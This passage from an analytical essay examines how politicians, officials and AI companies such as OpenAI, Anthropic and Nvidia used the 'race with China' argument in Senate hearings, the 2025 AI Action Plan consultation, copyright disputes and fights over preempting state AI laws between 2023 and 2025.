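"It cannot be stopped" and "China must not win" often appear in the same speech. The first claim is an excuse for building AI, because it implies that restraint is futile whoever the competitors are. The second assumes that the outcome is still open and that what Americans do will affect it. It can be used to justify building AI, but it can also support restrictions, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to China.

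Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the second kind of claim on 25 July 2023. Blumenthal had called for an account in his opening remarks, which appear in the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept calling AI "scary", and that the witnesses' written testimony had in a way reinforced the nightmares.

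In his opening statement, Amodei said he would not have founded Anthropic "if I did not believe AI's benefits could outweigh its ...". This justification rests on AI's benefits, and it too involves no rival. He also hoped that other companies would copy Anthropic's safety methods in "a race to the top on safety", which makes competition a reason for taking part.

Amodei then described a danger that made the justification harder to accept. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Current systems could supply some of the specialist knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. If the trend continued, they might supply all of it within two or three years. Amodei asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on company servers, to preserve the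 US lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He also asked for mandatory testing and auditing of new models, so his argument about the race included rules that would bind his own company.

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, testified on 12 September 2023 alongside Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). The challenge to both companies was the framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley had published the week before. Smith backed it, so he had little to explain.

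According to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2023), Dally said that AI was already out of the bottle but that humans would always decide how much discretion to give it. He called "frontier models", the much larger systems that might match or exceed human abilities, "science fiction". He also said that no company or country could impose a "chokepoint" on AI development, so regulation had to be multilateral. Dally thus denied that there was much to answer for, by calling the most dangerous systems fictional, and argued that unilateral limits would be futile. But he also wanted lawmakers to weigh security concerns against preserving the US lead.

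These positions are hard to reconcile. If anyone can send AI software around the world at the press of a button, as Dally said, a national lead is difficult to keep. The argument could still hold if AI in general will spread regardless but the best systems depend on scarce chips and skills. In that case, though, a chokepoint may exist after all. Altman had told Durbin in May that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive chips gave the US real power to set international standards. Nvidia designs many of those chips, so its own business would be part of any chokepoint.

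The table shows what each speaker wanted to follow from his claim.

| Speaker | Claim | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Booker, May 2023 | Nobody can stop AI | Advice on forming an agency |
| Blumenthal, May 2023 | The world will not wait, and adversaries are moving ahead | Safeguards but no flat pause |
| Welch, May 2023 | America should lead | A US agency ahead of international rules |
| Altman, May 2023 | Heavy rules could let China move faster | A licensing agency that avoids this |
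| Blumenthal, July 2023 | AI is "an inexorable flow of development" | Licensing, testing and limits on some uses |
| Amodei, July 2023 | The US must keep its lead | Secure chips, and tests and audits of new models |
| Dally, September 2023 | AI is out of the bottle, and the US lead needs protecting | Multilateral rules and caution about restrictions |

Blumenthal's July remark may also have served to explain his own conduct. He had just described frightened constituents, who could reasonably ask why Congress did not simply stop the technology. "We can condemn it, we can regret it, but it is real" is an answer that excuses Congress as much as the companies.

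China also came up as a bad model for regulation, an argument that would hold even if China were far behind in AI. At the hearing on election deepfakes, Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of Deep Media, warned senators against adopting the kind of regulation that China had. He agreed that "something needs to be done", but he contrasted China's state-driven approach with a market-driven American one.

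### Leach's study of the six hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. She sorted statements into themes and looked for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. She found three: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies must build it to protect the country's interests and values. She calls the last one AI nationalism. In her view, these ideas made alternative policies look impossible or un-American and let speculative future benefits outweigh present harms.

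Leach's quotations clearly show that senators held these ideas. Blumenthal spoke of curing cancer and slowing climate change in much the same terms as the companies. Leach also quotes him as saying in July that a pause was not going to happen because a gold rush was under way. The transcripts give weaker support to her claim that senators took the ideas from industry. She quotes Dally's remark about the genie and then says that Booker used the same metaphor, but Booker spoke in May and Dally in September. She also presents Coons as taking up a nationalism that industry had laid out, but two of the industry witnesses she quotes before him, Gupta and Dally, testified months after he spoke. Altman's opening statement about US leadership did come before Coons spoke and would have been better evidence.

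Several quotations also read differently in context. Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle" as the premise of a question about how to build an agency, just after calling it unacceptable for Congress to do little or nothing. In the transcript, Durbin ends his list of AI's benefits by saying that the danger is profound as well. Leach puts Senator Amy Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" next to Gupta's case for a market-driven approach, but Klobuchar used it while asking for guardrails and complaining that Congress was starting to defer to the rest of the world. Leach also cites Altman's wish to protect small companies as a case for "unfettered" development, but he expressed it while explaining which systems should need a license "in a very intense way".

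The paper also has slips in its figures and labels. Leach's description of her methods and her list of participants both give 21 witnesses, but elsewhere she writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. By her categories, ten of the 21 belonged to the technology industry at the time, including Marcus and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom she also classes as academics. Without those two, eight of the 21 spoke for technology companies. Company witnesses were the majority at the first three hearings combined, which dealt with general rules (five of nine), and at the hearing on election deepfakes (three of four). Hendrix (2024) lists four witnesses at the last hearing, in September 2024, two of them former employees of Google and OpenAI.

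Leach also places Dally's remark about the US lead at the first hearing, but Dally did not testify there. The official hearing numbers for 2023 are Senate Hearing 118-037 for May, 118-108 for July and 118-154 for September. The September number is on the title page of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* for that date.

Leach's argument is strongest on the question of a pause. Her claim that Blumenthal and Altman would not consider regulation that slowed AI development is too broad, since an agency that can refuse a license could certainly slow a company down. But when a pause came up in May, Blumenthal and Booker ruled it out in a few sentences, without asking how one might work or what the US would lose by it. Both treated it as common knowledge that a pause was impossible, as people do when an account matches their background expectations.

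### Licensing, liability and what became of the bills

Senators asked for more regulation as the 2023 hearings went on, which they would not have done if they had accepted the race as a reason to leave companies alone. Graham wanted an agency that could put a company out of business by revoking its license. Hawley said agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting people sue instead. When Marcus objected that lawsuits were slow, Hawley asked how IBM would like a suit for $100 billion.

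By July Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In September their framework proposed a licensing regime run by an independent body, legal liability for harm, and export controls to keep advanced AI from China and other adversaries. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, described the September hearing as a discussion of how Congress could legislate with enforceable safeguards. In the case of export controls, the senators used the China argument to propose restricting what companies could sell.

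That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill or a law based on the framework, and the bill lapsed. Congress also did not create the licensing agency Altman had proposed. Fortune (2025) recalled his proposal when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that he and Smith urged lawmakers at that hearing to take a hands-off approach.

The hearings suggest that the bills failed for reasons other than the race claim. Durbin said in May 2023 that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down. Hawley said in July that he had seen much talk about regulating large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" to bring serious legislation to a vote. He blamed the leaders of both parties. The bills he was describing had stalled before anyone at the hearing cited a race with China over AI.

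## OpenAI's 2025 requests to the White House and the Senate

By early 2025 the federal government was making the race argument itself. Three days after returning to office, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for the United States to keep its dominance in AI. In February his Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited public comment on a planned AI Action Plan. OSTP asked what would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Lynne Parker, a senior OSTP official, called the consultation a first step toward securing that dominance, according to Lima-Strong's *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (2025).

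Senators had asked Sam Altman in 2023 what he was afraid of, whereas OSTP asked companies which rules were holding them back and had already given them a reason for removing those rules. This was close to a cooperative account offered to a whole industry. The companies still had to explain themselves, because each rule they wanted to escape protected somebody, such as authors or the residents of a state. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments, and Just Security lists think tanks, business groups and the publishers' News/Media Alliance among the respondents.

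### Five requests and their race claims

OpenAI (2025) sent a fifteen-page submission on 13 March, signed by Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 and that American AI built on democratic principles had to prevail over its authoritarian rival. Each of the submission's five sets of proposals included its own version of this claim.

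| What OpenAI asked for | The race claim that supported it |
|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | A patchwork of state rules weakens American leadership, and states can enforce their rules more easily against American firms than Chinese ones |
| Export rules that open more countries to American AI and close China off | The US must get as much of the world as possible to build on its systems, because China will push its own on countries that need them |
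| A copyright policy that lets models go on learning from copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use whatever data they like |
| Public finance, faster permits and priority supplies for data centers and power | If the US is slow, global investment will flow to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs |
| Faster federal purchasing of AI and money for custom national security models | China is moving toward ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

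Some of these requests would make sense even without competition from China. OpenAI complained that federal security approval for cloud software takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards, with no clear evidence of extra protection. If that is right, the government should speed up the process whatever China does. OpenAI also sells AI to the government, so it would profit from the change. The copyright request depends more on competition with China, because it asks the government to side with AI companies against authors who say they are losing something.

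OpenAI described the American lead as real but "not wide" and narrowing, to make it plausible that the United States could soon fall behind. Its evidence was R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. OpenAI said R1's reasoning was at best on par with that of several American models, but that R1 was worth noting as a gauge of the competition.

OpenAI also listed four of China's strategic advantages. The Chinese state can mobilize resources quickly, and it can spread its systems through the Belt and Road program of foreign infrastructure projects. The other two advantages come from democracies' own laws: American state laws on AI, and copyright rules that do not clearly protect AI training. Washington can do little about how China mobilizes resources, but it could remove the last two advantages by granting OpenAI's requests.

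### The claim about fair use

*Fair use* is the doctrine in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Several authors and publishers were already suing AI companies for training models on their work, and the companies pleaded fair use. OpenAI made its case to the White House in four steps:

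1. Its models extract patterns from works instead of replicating them for the public, so training is the kind of transformative use that the doctrine protects.
2. Fair use helps to explain why America has so many AI startups, whereas the European Union lets copyright holders opt out of data mining, which makes training data harder to rely on.
3. Chinese developers will have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted data.
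4. If American companies lack fair use access while the Chinese have everything, "the race for AI is effectively over".

The first two steps justify training without mentioning a race. The third introduces the race claim, which turns a dispute between companies and authors into a matter of national security. OpenAI added that strict American rules would do little for creators because Chinese companies probably already had the same works. That resembles a denial of injury, because it implies that the authors have little left to lose.

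The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. A company that loses fair use loses free access, but it can still buy a license. OpenAI had already signed licensing deals with publishers such as Axel Springer and News Corp, but its copyright proposals did not discuss licensing. To reach its conclusion, it needed to show that paying would be impossible, or so expensive that the US would lose its lead. OpenAI also wrote that government-held data would matter more if copyright rules tightened, which only makes sense if American companies would still be competing under those rules.

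The requests were milder than this language. OpenAI wanted the government to resist foreign copyright regimes, assess how much data American firms could obtain, open up more government data, and monitor lawsuits, "weighing in" where important principles were at risk. ETCentric's *OpenAI and Google Press for Relief on Copyright, State Laws* (2025) described OpenAI as urging the administration to declare training fair use, and reported that Google's submission largely made the same points. Such a declaration could not settle a private lawsuit. The administration could file briefs or propose a law, but judges would decide the pending cases.

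### The Copyright Office and the judges

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, published a pre-publication version of its report on AI training on 9 May 2025. The Office concluded that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. In its view, companies exceeded the established limits of fair use when they made commercial use of vast numbers of works to produce content competing with them, especially if they had obtained the works illegally. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

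The Office responded to the leadership argument by writing that supporting both the technology and the creative industries would best serve American leadership in AI, and that licensing could let innovation continue. It accepted the goal but not the claim that reaching it requires free training data. Trump's administration dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. Critics connected the two events because of their timing, but that does not establish why she was dismissed.

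In June, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the use of books to train AI. In one case, authors had sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June that training on the books was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that scanning the purchased copies was also fair use. He refused to excuse the company for building a library from pirated copies, and sent that part of the case toward trial. He based his reasoning on the ordinary fair use factors, not on foreign competition.

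Anthropic won on training without needing the race claim. The facts of the case also bear on OpenAI's claim. Anthropic had lawfully obtained enormous numbers of books by buying them. In September 2025, shortly after raising $13 billion from investors, it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement covered past piracy, so it does not show what a license for training would cost, but it does suggest that a leading company can survive a very large copyright bill. It also removed the obvious opportunity for an appeals court to review Alsup's view of training.

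Judge Vince Chhabria answered an argument much closer to OpenAI's when he decided a case that thirteen authors had brought against Meta. Meta had said that the public interest would suffer if AI developers could not train on copyrighted text without paying. On 25 June Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology. He reasoned that companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it, and would find a way to pay for the works if they were as necessary as the companies claimed.

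Chhabria rejected the plea of necessity by pointing to a feasible alternative, as Shaw's explanation of excuses would predict. Meta still won because Chhabria found that the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books, but he said that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. A separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated files remained in the case.

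His answer does not refute a narrower claim about the race. If American companies must pay and Chinese companies do not, the Americans carry an extra cost, even if it does not stop them. How much that matters depends on how large the cost is compared with what they spend on chips, power and staff. OpenAI's submission did not estimate the cost.

### The Action Plan and the president's remarks

The administration published its plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025) opens by declaring that the US is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it likens to the space race. The officials who signed the introduction wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They plainly held the race claim as their own view. But Trump's order and OSTP's invitation had used the language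 of dominance before OpenAI wrote its submission, so the plan's wording is not evidence that OpenAI persuaded them.

What the government granted is better evidence, and the match with OpenAI's requests is uneven:

- On state laws, the White House told agencies to consider a state's regulatory climate when they hand out AI-related funds, but said that Washington should not interfere with states' prudent laws. OpenAI had asked for more.
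- On infrastructure, it proposed new exemptions from environmental review for data centers and more federal land to build them on, both close to what OpenAI and others wanted.
- On adoption, it proposed that all federal employees whose work could benefit should have access to advanced language models, as far as practicable.
- On data, it proposed secure access to restricted federal datasets and an online portal for finding them. OpenAI had asked for more government data as part of its copyright strategy.

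The plan contains nothing on fair use. Publishers Weekly (2025) found a single mention of intellectual property, in a passage about security risks to American AI companies, so the mention concerns property those companies own. The Association of American Publishers welcomed parts of the plan and pointed out that it did not include the reductions in copyright protection that some technology companies had advocated.

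Trump took a different position the same afternoon, at a Washington summit hosted by the *All-In* podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum. He said an AI program could not succeed if developers had to pay for every book or article, which he called "not doable". Publishers Weekly reports that he compared training to a person gaining knowledge from a book, and said of paying every content provider, "China's not doing it". Clifford (2025), in *Trump Says AI Should Be Able to Use Some Copyrighted Material*, reports that Trump also said nobody could copy or plagiarize an article, but that AI had to be allowed to learn from one without thousands of contract negotiations.

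Trump's response came the closest of any official response to fully accepting OpenAI's fair-use claim, because he repeated the explanation as his own. But OpenAI had argued mainly that the US could lose to China, while Trump argued mainly that paying for copyrighted material was impractical and mentioned China in support. A listener who knows about licensing can respond to the argument about impracticality without taking a view on China.

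The setting favored Trump. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) lists the chief executives of the chip companies Nvidia and AMD among the people he referred to in the speech. Trump said his advisers had warned him the position would be unpopular, and the audience applauded.

Administration officials soon narrowed what the president had said. According to Publishers Weekly, they told Politico that the courts should decide whether training on copyrighted works was legal. This was a referral in Scott and Lyman's sense. The president had accepted the account in public, but that day's plan and three executive orders did not change the law on training.

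Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearings, had already rejected it. On 21 July they introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that trained models on their copyrighted works or personal data without express consent. Hawley accused AI companies of "robbing the American people blind". By describing the conduct as theft, he made the race an illegitimate account in Scott and Lyman's sense, since few people accept competition as a reason for robbery. Blumenthal, who had said in 2023 that the world would not wait, now argued that safeguards were urgent because the technology was moving so fast.

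### The same race, with different requests

Anthropic (2025) answered the same consultation on 6 March, a week before OpenAI. It also endorsed American dominance and warned about China. It expected powerful AI, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work on their own for days or weeks, as soon as late 2026 or 2027. From these premises it drew requests for more government capacity and tighter controls:

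- The government should preserve the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models, and develop national security tests for powerful models, foreign and domestic.
- It should extend its limits on chip sales to China and spend more on enforcing them.
- It should set security standards for the computing clusters on which companies train and run AI, and let intelligence agencies and laboratories share warnings of threats.

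Both companies cited DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI used it as evidence that the American lead had become narrow, and therefore as an argument for freer access to data, though it also criticized the model's safety. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about making biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was clear, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test such models quickly. It also reported concerning improvements in the ability of its own newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to help with parts of biological weapons development. It said that if evidence showed critical national security risks, the law should require developers like itself to test for them.

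In their submissions, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what threatens the American lead. OpenAI attributes much of the threat to American rules that slow American companies, and wants those rules loosened. Anthropic attributes much of it to the chance that China will obtain American chips or steal American models, and wants both guarded better. Someone who believes that China is close behind could support either program, or both, and would still have to decide which threat is larger.

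Anthropic requested help for AI companies as well as restrictions. It wanted 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027, faster permits and much wider government use of AI, which would help its sales. Export controls mainly restrict the companies that make and sell chips. The proposal that could have burdened Anthropic most, mandatory testing, was conditional on future evidence. A skeptic could therefore suspect Anthropic's motives too, but would have more reason to if every request had given the company more freedom.

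Anthropic's submission mentioned neither copyright nor state AI laws, even though authors had been suing the company since 2024. The company may have thought the pending case was better argued in court, or it may have preferred to make requests that set it apart from its rivals.

After the plan came out, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. It had grounds to say so, since the plan proposed federal evaluations of advanced models, stronger enforcement of export controls and a center for sharing threat information. OpenAI could have made a similar claim about permits, adoption and federal data. But both companies had asked for faster permits and more federal use of AI, and the administration had already wanted some of these things, so nobody can attribute the plan to either submission with much confidence. Anthropic kept asking for strict export controls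 and transparency standards, which it now described as crucial to securing American leadership.

### "Winning the AI Race" in the Senate

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025, after the submissions and before the plan. The title shows that the committee had adopted the race framing before anyone spoke. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman, said in his opening statement that America should beat China by outracing it in innovation, and should not impose European-style regulation on developers. He praised the light regulation of the early internet and promised a bill to let AI companies test products with relief from some federal rules. Altman then testified with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power.

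The witnesses had little need to persuade the chairman that there was a race, so they could concentrate on what winning required. Their answers followed their businesses fairly closely. Altman asked for infrastructure, above all energy and data centers, and for a single light federal framework in place of many state ones. Smith wanted faster federal permits, money for basic research and more skilled workers, such as electricians. Su stressed computing power, open technical standards, domestic manufacturing and talent. Intrator, whose company makes long-term investments in data centers, asked for more energy, simpler permits and predictable policy. All four also wanted access to foreign markets.

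Altman's answer on prior approval is the clearest contrast with 2023, when he proposed a licensing agency. In 2025 he told Cruz that requiring government approval before companies could release AI would be "disastrous". He also said that some policy was good but could easily go too far.

Altman's two positions do not strictly contradict each other. His 2023 proposal exempted the models of that year and applied to much more capable ones, whereas Cruz was asking about a European-style system. But models had become more capable by 2025, so by his earlier reasoning the case for a license should have grown stronger. He may have changed his mind about the drawbacks of regulation, or about how much delay America could risk. He may also have been adapting to his audience, since the senators in 2023 wanted help designing an agency and Cruz, the chairman in 2025, wanted reasons not to have one. The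 testimony alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Cruz, the chairman, accepted the race claim. He did not press the witnesses to defend it, and he offered the regulatory relief it was used to support. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, the bill he had promised, which would let companies apply for waivers from federal rules. His agreement is weak evidence that the witnesses convinced him, because he had made the claim himself at the start.

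Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked what the race was for, which race claims usually leave vague. Most challenges to these claims concern whether the race exists or whether a company really has to run in it. Even a listener who believes that China is close behind could fairly ask Schatz's question.

In 2025, companies and officials meant different things by winning the AI race. Smith told the committee that the winner would be the country whose technology was most widely adopted by the rest of the world. Anthropic cared most about who would be ahead when powerful AI arrived, perhaps within two years. OpenAI named China's ambition to lead by 2030, but it also wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American systems. These goals call for different policies. A country that wants the most customers should sell its technology widely, while one that wants to build a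 particular system first has reason to withhold chips and guard its laboratories.

In his statement at the front of the White House plan, Trump said the goal was to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A country can always lose a position it has to maintain, so a race defined this way has no end. A company could cite the race for as long as any rival remained, and a legislator who had agreed to suspend a rule until America won would never reach the point of restoring it.

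## The attempts to block US state AI laws, 2024 to 2026

In 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. It argued, as it already had in California, that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies so much that the country would lose its lead to China. Between 2024 and 2026, companies and their political allies made this argument to a governor, both chambers of Congress and the president, with very different results.

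The claim has three steps: states write differing rules, complying with all of them slows companies down, and the delay lets China catch up. A listener can accept the first and third steps but doubt the second. The claim is also an argument against having many rules, not against having strict ones. Either one demanding federal law or no law at all would end the patchwork, so a listener has reason to ask what the speaker would put in place of the state laws.

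### SB 1047 in California

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.

OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI shared the aim of safe development but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. He argued that federal agencies had the expertise to deal with threats such as biological weapons, and that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over countries like China. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

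That last warning is about competition between states. If an engineer moves from San Francisco to Austin, California loses talent but the United States does not. Kwon combined this race with the national one by referring to the lead held by "the U.S. and California", which gave a governor a local reason to worry about the national race.

Kwon said that OpenAI wanted federal rules instead. But the three bills in Congress that he said OpenAI supported would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, widened access to research resources and promoted AI education. As he described them, none would have placed a safety duty on OpenAI. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had identified a weakness in the race claim as an explanation, which is that it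 applies equally well to any state bill on frontier AI and so didn't show what was wrong with his.

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, by 41 votes to 9 according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The veto was the outcome OpenAI wanted, but Newsom's reasons differed from the company's.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that it would have applied strict standards to basic uses of a large system while ignoring smaller, specialized models that might prove just as dangerous. He also mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation and boasted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he named neither China nor any other rival, and the only race he mentioned was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy".

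He also rejected the premise of OpenAI's letter, disagreeing with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. His main complaint could even support a wider law than Wiener's, since a bill that regulated by actual risk might cover companies that SB 1047 did not.

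Newsom showed one sign of acceptance, granting the request, but did not repeat the explanation. Other arguments may have influenced him in private. Kwon noted in his letter that Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation had already urged a veto, and Engadget reported that the Chamber of Commerce had too. Still, Newsom's veto message explained his decision to the legislators who had passed the bill, and he evidently did not think that competition with China was the reason to give them.

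OpenAI made the claim to Newsom again in a letter of 11 August 2025. Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from inconsistent rules on their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulations had burdened California's aerospace industry.

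Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier safety law, the following month. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Lehane had asked for a particular route to compliance, not a veto, so Newsom did not fully reject his request by signing the law. But Newsom did choose to regulate after hearing the China argument twice.

### The ten-year moratorium

In Washington, the same claim supported a much broader measure. In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to the budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

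Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traced the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" modeled on a 1998 law that kept states from taxing internet access. Senator Ted Cruz cited the same law at his "Winning the AI Race" hearing on 8 May 2025. At the end of the hearing, he asked the four executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period for states. Sam Altman said he wasn't sure what that meant, but that one light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me". The others agreed.

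Cruz had supplied both the proposal and the reason for it, but OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws two months before. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had also said it would be hard to comply with fifty sets of rules, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*.

The moratorium's supporters in the House offered several reasons:

- Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the committee's chairman, said that state laws could "jeopardize our technological leadership", as the privacy professionals' association reported in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.
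- Gus Bilirakis of Florida said that heavy-handed regulation would hand leadership in AI to China, according to The Washington Times (2025).
- Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told the committee that Europe would never let its member states regulate AI by themselves. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* also reports the case made by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that the pause would help small companies rather than the giants.

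Heather's comparison with the European Union supports less than he wanted. The EU does have a single rulebook for AI, but it is the kind that Cruz had just blamed for Europe's economic weakness. The EU example shows that a large market can replace many laws with one, but the moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them, at least at first.

Guthrie's reason was also partly shaped by Senate rules, which let members strike provisions from a budget bill if they are extraneous to the budget. The Republicans therefore needed to connect state AI laws to federal spending. The clause appeared alongside $500 million for new AI systems in the federal government, and Guthrie presented it as a way to protect that project.

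The committee approved the budget text 30 to 24, along party lines, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025). The full House passed the bill on 22 May, but members were voting on Trump's entire budget, so the vote is weak evidence of what they thought of the race claim. The committee's actions are better evidence, because it had rejected an amendment to remove the clause and its leaders had repeated the claim as their own.

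Gilad Abiri, a law professor, treats the moratorium as the high point of a wider belief that nations must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the oversight lost. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A supporter of the moratorium could use the same figures to argue that the United States has no time to spare, but Abiri replies that a lead that disappears within months does not justify giving up safeguards.

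### Ninety-nine to one

Under the Senate's version, states that enforced their AI laws risked losing federal broadband money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund of about $42 billion. Legislators from all fifty states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Blackburn abandoned it within a day.

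On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes a statement in which Blackburn said the compromise could let big technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own protections for children's safety and privacy online. On the Senate floor she said, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology" (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). She listed bills that Congress had failed to pass and said the states had acted instead.

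Democrats gave overlapping reasons. Ed Markey said that Congress would not sell out children to enrich "Big Tech billionaires", according to The Seattle Medium's *Senate removes AI regulation moratorium*. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, called the compromise a giveaway to technology companies. Senators from both parties thus alleged a selfish motive, as the critics in Robison's experiments did. These allegations did not necessarily decide the vote, because many senators had also heard from their governors.

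The margin makes the defeat look larger than it was. After Blackburn withdrew from the deal, Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina was the only senator who voted to keep it. By then, a vote to keep it would have achieved nothing and offended a governor or an attorney general at home.

The senators who led the opposition did not reject the race either. Cantwell accepted that the country was in a race but opposed the moratorium that the race was supposed to justify. She said at the May hearing that she was "all for winning" and wanted to win against China, according to the transcript of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). After the vote, she said that removing the moratorium would let Congress write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI" while protecting consumers, according to the committee's *Senate Strikes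 AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Trump returned to the idea in November 2025, but this second attempt also failed. On social media he told House Republicans to put a ban on state AI regulation into the annual defense bill or to pass it separately, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering it. Trump argued, among other things, that AI investment was driving the economy and that some states were forcing "DEI ideology" into models, a reference to diversity programs. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) quotes an advocate at the consumer group Public Citizen complaining that the companies wanted to block state laws while refusing to support meaningful federal ones.

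Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In its statement of purpose, he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and continued, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation."

He made three complaints about state laws: that they create fifty regulatory regimes, which is hardest on start-ups; that some push companies to build ideological bias into their models, his example being a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination; and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. Only the first is the patchwork claim, and the other two do not depend on competition with China.

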